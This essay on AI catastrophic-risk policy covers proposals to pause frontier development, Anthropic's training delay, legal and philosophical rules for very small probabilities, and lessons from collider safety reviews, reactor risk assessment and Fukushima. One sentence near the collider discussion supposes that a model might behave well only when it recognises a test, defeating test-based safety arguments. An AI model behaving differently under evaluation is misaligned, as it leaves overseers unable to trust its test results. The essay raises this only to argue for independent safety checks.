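Holding back can mean anything from delaying one model to banning a whole kind of research. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban and thought private companies should not make such decisions alone. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

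The AI Futures Project has set out a more detailed proposal. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), its forecaster Eli Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. The aim is to prevent anyone from building an existentially dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to make it safe.

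This position has some support in professional ethics. The Association for Computing Machinery's code forbids releasing a system if its makers cannot keep reassessing its risks, and structural engineers are expected not to build a bridge if they cannot make it stand up. The comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because Hubinger has admitted that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Anthropic could answer that it has not built a superintelligence yet and may find a solution before it does.

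Opponents of building advanced AI can also object that planning itself may lend legitimacy to a project that should not go ahead. A company with an emergency procedure and a safety team looks responsible, and regulators may ask whether the procedure is thorough instead of whether the company should be building the system at all. The blogger paddo makes a similar complaint about Dario Amodei, who told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and had just published a proposal under which Anthropic would keep building.

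The complaint is fair when a plan names no circumstances in which the company would stop. It is a weaker argument against planning in general, because companies are building advanced AI whether or not they have plans. Anthropic, for example, did not stop even though it lacked a plan to align superintelligence. If engineers refused to write emergency procedures, companies would probably build the same systems with worse procedures. A pause would need planning too, since somebody would have to decide what it covered, how to detect cheating and what evidence would justify ending it.

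### Rivals and delayed benefits

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two main reasons for building AI: otherwise, humanity would lose the benefits, or authoritarian governments would get the technology. He argues for slowing down so that safety work can keep up, and has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

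The argument about rivals is a strong objection to one company stopping alone, since the most cautious company would lose its influence over how the technology develops. But it is a much weaker objection to an agreement that binds everyone, and a company that relies on the argument ought to be working for such an agreement. Every competitor can also use the argument, including the least careful.

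An agreement among American companies might not be enough. Amodei thinks their models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than that lead allows, so he thinks international coordination will probably be necessary. He reads Amodei as hoping to achieve nearly as much with a domestic slowdown. Nobody knows how long it will take to learn to align a superintelligence, and much of their disagreement is about this.

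Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Delaying AI would mean that some other people also die shortly before their disease becomes curable.

By a rough calculation, a one-year delay to advanced AI would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points to save more lives than it loses. This assumes that advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total, which is 0.25 per cent of the eight billion people alive. If the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, the delay would have to remove more than one-fortieth of it. If the risk is only 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' figure, the delay would have to remove about two-thirds of it.

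The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and the chance that a delay would let a more reckless developer take the lead, which would weaken it. It also assumes that people use the year to improve safety. If nobody does, the pause mostly postpones the danger, although that still has some value to the people who live longer as a result.

AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should progress even before the events of 2026. Grace and colleagues asked them what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Slower progress was chosen by 35 per cent, including 5 per cent who chose "much slower", while 27 per cent chose the current speed and 39 per cent chose faster progress. Evidently, many researchers who saw a real chance of extinction did not think a drastic slowdown was the best response.

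### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

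*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model, the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the pause, so most of the progress toward more capable models does too.

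Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making later models more capable. Lifland expects this measure to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four, if it stays in force as AI takes over more of the research. Amodei wants a law that would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

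Lifland's figure of two to three days measures only how much extra time the delay gave the world, which was very little. A delay can also let a company improve its security before it builds a model worth stealing, which reduces the risk of theft even if the company finishes the model at almost the same time. If the six weeks leave Anthropic's next model harder to steal and better aligned, the delay will have been useful planning.

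The delay shows that a leading company can stop a major training run before anything has gone wrong, which some people thought competition would prevent. But Anthropic itself chose the length of the delay, the conditions for restarting and the standard of safety. Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proves impossible has the same weakness, since the people who would have to reach that conclusion have a great deal to lose by it. Outsiders can check some of the company's reasoning, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, but they cannot make the company stop. Amodei himself wants governments to have the power to block the training and release of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

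## How small a probability may be ignored

A government with the power to block dangerous models would need a way to decide how much danger is too much. Engineers need one too, because they don't have time to plan for every possible disaster. Courts, safety regulators and philosophers have developed several rules for this, and an invented case shows where the rules conflict.

Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a million deaths, and a precaution costing $50 million a year would cut that chance by a fifth. Now suppose the chance is 1 in a billion and everything else is the same. The precaution may be worth taking in the first case even if the risk in the second could be ignored.

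### Expected loss

At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the system would kill an average of 100 people a year. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The precaution would prevent a fifth of that loss, or $200 million, for $50 million, so a company that decides by expected loss should pay for it. At 1 in a billion, the expected loss is $10,000 a year, and the precaution would prevent $2,000 of it, which amounts to saving one life every 5,000 years on average.

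The precaution breaks even at a chance of 1 in 40,000, but that figure depends on the precaution's price. An equally effective one that cost $1,000 a year would be worth buying even if the chance were 1 in a billion. People who go by expected loss, as Jones does in his model of safety spending, dismiss a danger when every available precaution costs more than it would save, not just because the danger is improbable.

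### The Learned Hand test

American negligence law has a similar test, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit case *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In that case, six barges broke loose from a New York pier one afternoon in January 1944, after a tug's crew had adjusted the ropes. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the man in charge had left the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

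Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the injury that would result (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who fails to take a precaution is liable if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

In the invented case, *B* is $50 million and *P* × *L* is $1 billion, but it is fairer to compare *B* with the $200 million that the precaution would save. Hand's decision about the man's absence supports this comparison. The tug's crew would have ignored any protest about the ropes, so Hand did not reduce the owner's compensation for the collision. He reduced it only for the sinking, which someone aboard could have prevented. By this comparison, leaving out the precaution is negligent at a probability of 1 in 10,000 and reasonable at 1 in a billion.

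Hand had no figures to put into the formula and offered it only to make the idea clearer. The court ruled only that the owner should have had someone aboard the barge during daylight working hours. Hand did not decide whether custom might excuse an unattended barge at night.

A larger problem for AI is that a company can't pay for a million deaths. At $10 million a life, the damages would be $10 trillion, but a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that. If the yearly chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the company's expected loss is $50 million a year, and a precaution that costs $50 million would save it only $10 million. A company that cared only about lawsuits would therefore refuse to take the precaution, even though the public would gain four times what it cost.

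### Gross disproportion

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can act before anyone is hurt. British law requires many employers to reduce risks "as low as is reasonably practicable". According to HSE, the key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An owner could leave out a measure only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

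A measure may therefore cost more than it is worth and still be compulsory. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over the plant's 25-year life has an expected benefit of £9,283. HSE thinks a company is unlikely to have to spend more than ten times the benefit, or about £93,000 in this case.

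With the same factor of ten, a company would have to buy the $50 million precaution if the chance of disaster were above 1 in 400,000. At 1 in a billion, the precaution would cost 25,000 times as much as it saved, and the company could refuse it. HSE has no formula for the factor, but thinks it should rise with the risk. It also wants companies to take account of society's greater aversion to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

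HSE expects companies to deal only with hazards that are reasonably foreseeable, but whether they must consider an unlikely event such as an earthquake depends on how bad the consequences would be. It also does not let a company argue that it cannot afford a measure, or assume that a practice is good enough because the whole industry follows it. Both points would matter for AI, where careful companies compete with careless ones. But the legal basis is weaker than HSE's confidence might suggest. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, a trade-press article, notes that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 Act that HSE now enforces.

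### Fixed thresholds

A simpler approach is to choose a probability and ignore any outcome less likely than that. This is called a *de minimis* rule, after a legal maxim that Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, translates as "the law does not concern itself with trifles".

In 2001, *Reducing risks, protecting people*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set limits on any one person's annual risk of death. HSE treats a risk of 1 in a million as very low and does not usually ask companies to reduce it further unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. Between these levels, companies must keep reducing the risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper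 limits rarely come into play because most industries do much better. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, bases its own approach on the same framework.

Limits on each person's risk work badly for catastrophes. If a disaster that would kill a million people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening each year, the average number of deaths is 100 a year, whoever the victims are. But if they would all come from a country of 50 million people, each person there faces a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year, which is above HSE's lower limit. If they could be anyone among the world's eight billion people, each person's risk is 1 in 80 million, far below the limit. HSE recognises this problem and has separate criteria for accidents that kill many people at once. It based them on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns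 that these criteria may not suit very different dangers.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade therefore implies a yearly risk about a hundred times HSE's limit for the public.

Applying the threshold to the disaster itself avoids the problem of how many people share the risk. If a company ignores any event with a yearly chance below 1 in a million, it has to consider a disaster with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 but can ignore one with a chance of 1 in a billion. But the company can still evade the rule by describing the danger differently. If the 1-in-10,000 disaster could happen in 200 equally likely ways, each way has a yearly chance of 1 in 2 million and falls below the threshold. The company could also measure the risk by the day instead of the year, which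 lowers the chance of the disaster to about 1 in 3.65 million.

*How to discount small probabilities* (Pruss, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a game that pays *K* dollars, where *K* is a random whole number between −1 and some enormous number. The game is clearly worth playing, but each result is so improbable that a player who ignored small probabilities one at a time would ignore every possible win.

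A company can avoid this by adding up every route to a million or more deaths before comparing the total with the threshold, and by fixing the time period in advance. Two of the objections in *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) still apply. Below the threshold, people become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one. A company that ignored everything below 1 in a million would not spend a dollar to eliminate a 1 in 2 million chance that everyone on Earth would die. Thresholds are useful for deciding which dangers to examine closely, but they are a poor reason to refuse a cheap precaution.

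### Worst-case rules

Some people prefer to ignore probability and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the invented case, the precaution makes the disaster less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the worst outcome is a million deaths without the precaution and a million deaths plus a $50 million bill with it. Anyone who applied the rule strictly would reject the precaution and shut down the system, even if the chance of disaster were 1 in a billion.

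HSE has some sympathy with the idea behind such rules. It accepts that society regards certain consequences as too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". But it reports the criticism that worst-case scenarios may have little to do with reality, so people who rely on them overestimate risks, alarm the public and spend too much on safety.

Precautions also carry risks. A ban on one solvent may lead factories to use a more dangerous one, and a fan that removes fumes from a workshop may blow them at the neighbours. HSE also describes the protective fans that builders attach to scaffolding to catch falling objects. These protect passers-by, but a scaffolder could fall while putting them up. If the danger to scaffolders is greater than the danger to passers-by, even with proper controls, the builders should leave the fans off.

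At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the $50 million precaution saves an average of 20 lives a year. If it worked by taking an AI system out of hospitals whenever the system behaved oddly, and 25 patients a year died as a result, it would do more harm than good. At a probability of 1 in a billion, even one death every thousand years would outweigh its benefits. The shutdown that a strict worst-case rule recommends might also have a terrible worst outcome, for instance if the system was helping to detect epidemics, in which case the rule gives no clear answer.

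HSE itself takes a more moderate approach. It requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm could be irreversible or affect future generations. It does not treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, but it gives some weight to a long and thorough search that finds no such evidence.

The table shows how each rule treats the precaution, assuming that it has no harmful side effects.

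| Rule | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in a billion | Lowest yearly chance that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Buy it | Don't buy it | 1 in 40,000 |
| Learned Hand test | Negligent to omit it | Not negligent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Gross disproportion, factor of ten | Compulsory | Not compulsory | 1 in 400,000 |
| Threshold of 1 in a million | Consider the danger | Ignore the danger | Needs another rule |
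| Strict worst case | Shut the system down | Shut the system down | None |

### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Multiplying a tiny probability by vast stakes, the method Lin warned about, can make almost any precaution look worthwhile. At a probability of 1 in a billion, the $50 million precaution would not be worth buying even if the disaster killed everyone alive, but it would be if the company also counted a trillion future people.

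Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, a name that Bostrom (2009) credits to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's paper of the same name, a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. He claims to have magical powers and promises to give Pascal extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the chance that he will deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days for the contents of the wallet, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. On average, Pascal would receive 100 days for one. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

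Earlier in the conversation, Pascal gives a sensible reason to refuse. He thinks there may be a 1-in-1,000 chance that the mugger will return ten times the money, but a much smaller chance that he will return 2,000 times as much, since the mugger probably doesn't have that much. People who trust larger promises less are harder to exploit. This protects them completely only if their trust falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and multiplying probabilities by values doesn't guarantee that it will.

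In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. One of his arguments is that people live only once, and not long enough to expect to win a bet that pays off once in a quadrillion tries. This is his reply to a common defence of expected value, that someone who follows it will do well on average over many decisions.

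Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) answers that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but is less convincing in morality, because countless people make decisions that affect the world. Zhao's *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* similarly argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want a long series of moral decisions to follow expected value. These replies apply to professional work in one respect, since 1,000 companies that each ignore an independent 1-in-a-million chance of disaster together run a risk of about 1 in 1,000. They apply less well to extinction, because there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss.

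Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" to mean the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a certain, modest one. His example is a choice between spending $2,000 to save one person from malaria and spending it on research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. His intuition favours saving the person with malaria, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities because people treat even fairly large ones as zero. In one experiment he cites, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, the subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. Engineers who feel that a danger is negligible should therefore check how probable it is.

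Wilkinson argues that people should follow expected value, rather than simply assuming it. One of his arguments starts with saving one life for certain. Saving ten billion lives with a probability of 99.9999 per cent seems better, saving vastly more lives with a slightly lower probability seems better still, and so on. If every step is an improvement, a long enough series ends with a gamble that will almost certainly fail but is still better than the certain rescue. Wilkinson admits that someone could reject one of the steps while losing only a little plausibility.

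*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) tells a similar story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the chance of working by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

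Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to choose between options with tiny chances of huge outcomes must have at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a huge one. A *timid* theory allows someone to refuse a gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Beckstead and Thomas are reluctant to give up transitivity, which leaves them to choose between recklessness and timidity. They also describe a version for harms, in which a negatively reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of far more.

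Monton's proposal is timid, and timidity has strange consequences. If value has a ceiling, extra happiness counts for less as the world's total approaches it. Whether a gamble is worth taking today could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, because their happiness is part of the total. Russell (2021) examines arguments of this kind in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, and in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends one against Russell's objections. The dispute is unresolved, and an engineering standard should not depend on its outcome.

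The paradox arises only if the stakes can grow without limit, so an engineer who counts only people alive now does not face it. Counting only them is a decision about what an engineer's job covers, and it does not show that future people matter less. Beckstead and Thomas especially doubt that there is a point beyond which additional bad lives no longer make the world worse.

### Whether AI risk is that improbable

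Published estimates of AI risk are far higher than the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion. The lowest figure in the forecasting tournaments that Saeri and colleagues mention is 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000, for a catastrophe by 2030 that kills about 800 million people. That is a trillion times the probability in Bostrom's story. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100 is higher, at 0.38 per cent. Anyone who accepts even the lowest of these figures can argue for precautions by counting only people alive today. The estimates may be badly wrong, but an unreliable estimate of 1 in 10,000 is a different problem from a tiny probability.

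The argument can still involve a small probability, because one person's work rarely makes much difference. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) describes a mugger who claims no magical powers and relies instead on the minute chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's future. An engineer might likewise wonder whether an afternoon spent on a shutdown procedure has any real chance of preventing a catastrophe.

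Suppose that 10,000 engineers together reduce the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 100,000. Each engineer contributes an average reduction of 1 in a billion, which saves an expected eight lives when eight billion people are alive. If every engineer ignored their contribution because it was so small, an expected 80,000 more people would die. Professionals should therefore apply any threshold for ignoring small probabilities to the danger as a whole, not to each person's share of preventing it. This argument does not justify acts that have no plausible way of helping.

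A sceptic who rejects the published estimates and puts the chance at 1 in a billion needs a very reliable argument to justify such a small number. If the number is right, almost any costly precaution is a waste of money.

### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of a disaster if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

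P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only P(X | A). The final product is the extra risk that the report is wrong and the disaster happens.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader puts the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of the disaster if there is a flaw also at 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of 1 in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure and makes up nearly all of the total risk.

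In the invented case, the precaution would save only $2 million a year at 1 in a million, so that correction would not be enough to justify it. But if the reader put both the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw at 1 in 100, the total would be about 1 in 10,000, and the precaution would be well worth its price. Someone who has calculated a chance of 1 in a billion may therefore have to act as if it were 1 in 10,000. Even then, the precaution may cut the risk by less than a fifth, because its designers may have relied on the same flawed argument.

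Doubt about the reasoning behind an estimate has little effect on moderate probabilities. Ord and colleagues suggest that it might change 10 per cent to 10.001 per cent. But it can raise a tiny probability a great deal, because there is almost no room for it to fall. For the same reason, doubt should reduce extremely high estimates. If Yampolskiy is 99.99 per cent sure of catastrophe, but there is a 1 per cent chance that his reasoning is wrong and the odds would then be even, humanity's chance of escape rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

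Serious flaws in published research are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide the sources of error into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating, which was a failure of theory. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric.

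### The collider safety reviews

Ord and colleagues take their main example from particle colliders. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe, often at much higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. A 1999 analysis by Dar, De Rujula and colleagues used this reasoning to put the chance of disaster below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

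The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument in 2005. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if such disasters were common, the survivors would see much the same sky. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, but by then RHIC had run for five years on the flawed argument.

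The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider was better constructed. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued in 2008 that any black holes it produced would quickly decay. If that was wrong, the black holes would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that was wrong too, either the black holes would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument applies if the one before it fails, so the case is much stronger than any single argument.

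Ord and colleagues were still not satisfied. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the chance of disaster to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety case was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had shown this, and asked for more analysis by people from several disciplines. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. That could be the overall chance of disaster only if we were almost inconceivably sure of the physics.

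The weak point in Ord and colleagues' reasoning is the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed, which they admit is the hardest number to estimate. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and an error in a paper about black holes does not make black holes dangerous. If someone sets this number at 1 in a billion instead of 1 in 1,000, the problem disappears. Ord and colleagues reply that such confidence needs its own argument. That is fair when there is a plausible way for the disaster to happen, but it does not apply to dropping a pencil, because holding on to it seems just as likely to end the world.

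The paper also applies its method to itself. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that it is right raises an estimate of 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million.

Estimates of very small probabilities can be reliable when people understand the mechanism well, as they do with lotteries. AI developers lack that understanding, because they cannot fully predict what their models will do, and their theories are much less tested than those of particle physics. If a developer calculates that a powerful model has a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, that figure probably reflects the developer's assumptions more than the actual risk. Before treating the danger as negligible, the developer would have to multiply the chance that the calculation is wrong by the chance of catastrophe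 in that case, and show that the result is also negligible.

Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, looking for independent arguments, and having a "red team" argue for danger against a "blue team" that tries to assess it objectively. Independent arguments, like independent backups, are unlikely to fail together, but many safety arguments for AI depend on tests of the same model. If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, all of those arguments could fail at once.

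## What nuclear engineering shows

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb had to decide whether they could rule out that it would destroy the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in July 1942, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy they released might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon concluded from calculations that this could not happen.

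Hot air radiates energy, so the reaction could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the air lost it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first bombs exploded. Even with assumptions that favoured the reaction, they found that the air would lose energy faster than fusion released it. They thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

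Their report gives no probability. The "three in a million" figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In Buck's account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was above about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later rejected the story and insisted that ignition was impossible, not just improbable. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, a three-in-a-million chance meant an expected loss of almost 7,000 lives. If Buck was right, Compton was willing to accept that risk on behalf of people who knew nothing about it.

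The physicists did well to raise the question three years before the first test, and to look for a physical reason why the disaster could not happen. But the people who assessed the danger were also trying to build the bomb, and secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work. Such calculations could go badly wrong, as they did when bomb designers made a mistake about lithium-7 at Castle Bravo in 1954.

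### How engineers plan for a reactor accident

Reactor designers cannot rule out accidents in this way, so they plan for them. Much of the danger comes after a reactor shuts down, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, and the fuel melts if nothing carries that heat away. Cooling usually takes electricity, which the reactor no longer generates.

Planning starts with the design basis, the set of events that engineers build a plant to withstand. It might include a flood of a certain height or an earthquake of a certain strength, and anything worse is beyond the design basis. Engineers then add layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. A plant has systems to shut the reactor down, others to cool it, a strong container to hold radioactive material if cooling fails, and an evacuation plan in case the container leaks. The layers provide much less protection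 if one event can defeat several of them.

Analysts use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often a system will fail by combining the probabilities of the component failures that would lead to that outcome. Woody Epstein, a risk analyst at the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2011, describes the two diagrams that analysts usually draw: a fault tree, which works back from a failure to its possible causes, and an event tree, which traces what could happen after something goes wrong.

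Suppose a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every ten years on average, and has two backup diesel generators. The fault tree for "no power from the generators" has two branches. Either the generators break down separately, or a single cause, such as contaminated fuel, stops both. If each generator breaks down by itself 1 time in 50, both do so 1 time in 2,500, or 4 times in 10,000. If contaminated fuel stops them both 6 times in 10,000, the total is 10 in 10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The shared cause accounts for more than half of that total, although it is much rarer than a breakdown of one generator.

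The plant also has batteries. Suppose that 1 time in 10, workers fail to restore power before the batteries run out. The event tree then has three possible endings.

| After the grid connection fails | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Generators work | Safe | 0.0999 |
| Generators fail, workers restore power in time | Safe | 0.00009 |
| Generators fail, workers do not restore power in time | Core damage | 0.00001 |

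The yearly chance of core damage by this route is therefore 1 in 100,000. An analyst would repeat the calculation for burst pipes, fires and other starting points, and add up the results.

The total will be too low if the list of starting points leaves out an important one. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a tsunami that cuts the grid connection, floods both generators and destroys the roads that repair crews need. Such a tsunami makes all the later failures certain, so the yearly chance of core damage rises to about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the earlier figure. Epstein (2011) writes in *A Probabilistic Risk Assessment Practioner looks at the Great East Japan* that real assessments usually left out tsunamis caused by earthquakes, and also neglected damage to several reactors at once, aftershocks and emergencies lasting more than a day.

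### What the safety goals add up to

In 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted two safety goals for people living near a nuclear plant. Their risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of dying in other accidents, and their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. These limits are roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year. Regulators also use the probability of core damage, which is easier to calculate for each plant. Epstein gives the American and Japanese limit as 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

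That is a small risk for one reactor, but the world has more than 400. If 400 reactors each had exactly a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage a year, there would be one such accident every 25 years on average, and the chance of at least one in thirty years would be about 70 per cent. Core damage does not always release much radiation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania damaged much of the fuel but released relatively little radiation.

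The actual record is worse than the limit suggests. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) counts three severe accidents at civilian plants, two of which released large amounts of radiation. That is about one major release for every 7,500 years of reactor operation, or one every 19 years for a fleet of 400. An advisory group at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) believed that best practice would make major releases about fifteen times rarer, or one every 280 years for the same fleet. Two releases are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they are a good reason to doubt claims that existing plants were already that safe.

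The American goals also count only deaths. The Fukushima accident forced about 150,000 people from their homes and contaminated a large area, though radiation killed few of them, if any. A safety goal for AI that counted only deaths could miss a failure that left a country without working banks.

### The warnings at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the diesel generators started. About 45 minutes later, a tsunami destroyed the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea and knocked out all but one of the generators. Over the next three days, the reactors lost their cooling one by one, and their fuel melted.

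The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), originally planned for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that one from Chile had reached on the same coast in 1960. In 2002 it raised this to 5.7 metres, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The wave that hit the plant was about 13 metres high. The society later explained that its method used the largest recorded tsunami as a benchmark and did not cover everything that could happen to a plant if a bigger one struck.

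TEPCO's own researchers knew that a tsunami could exceed what the Fukushima plant was built to withstand. On their most conservative assumptions, they put the chance of a tsunami testing or overrunning the plant's defences at roughly 10 per cent in 50 years, according to Reuters' *Japan engineers knew tsunami could overwhelm Fukushima plant* (2011). Reuters dates the study to July 2007, but its description closely matches *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (2006), which TEPCO's researchers presented at a conference in Miami in July 2006.

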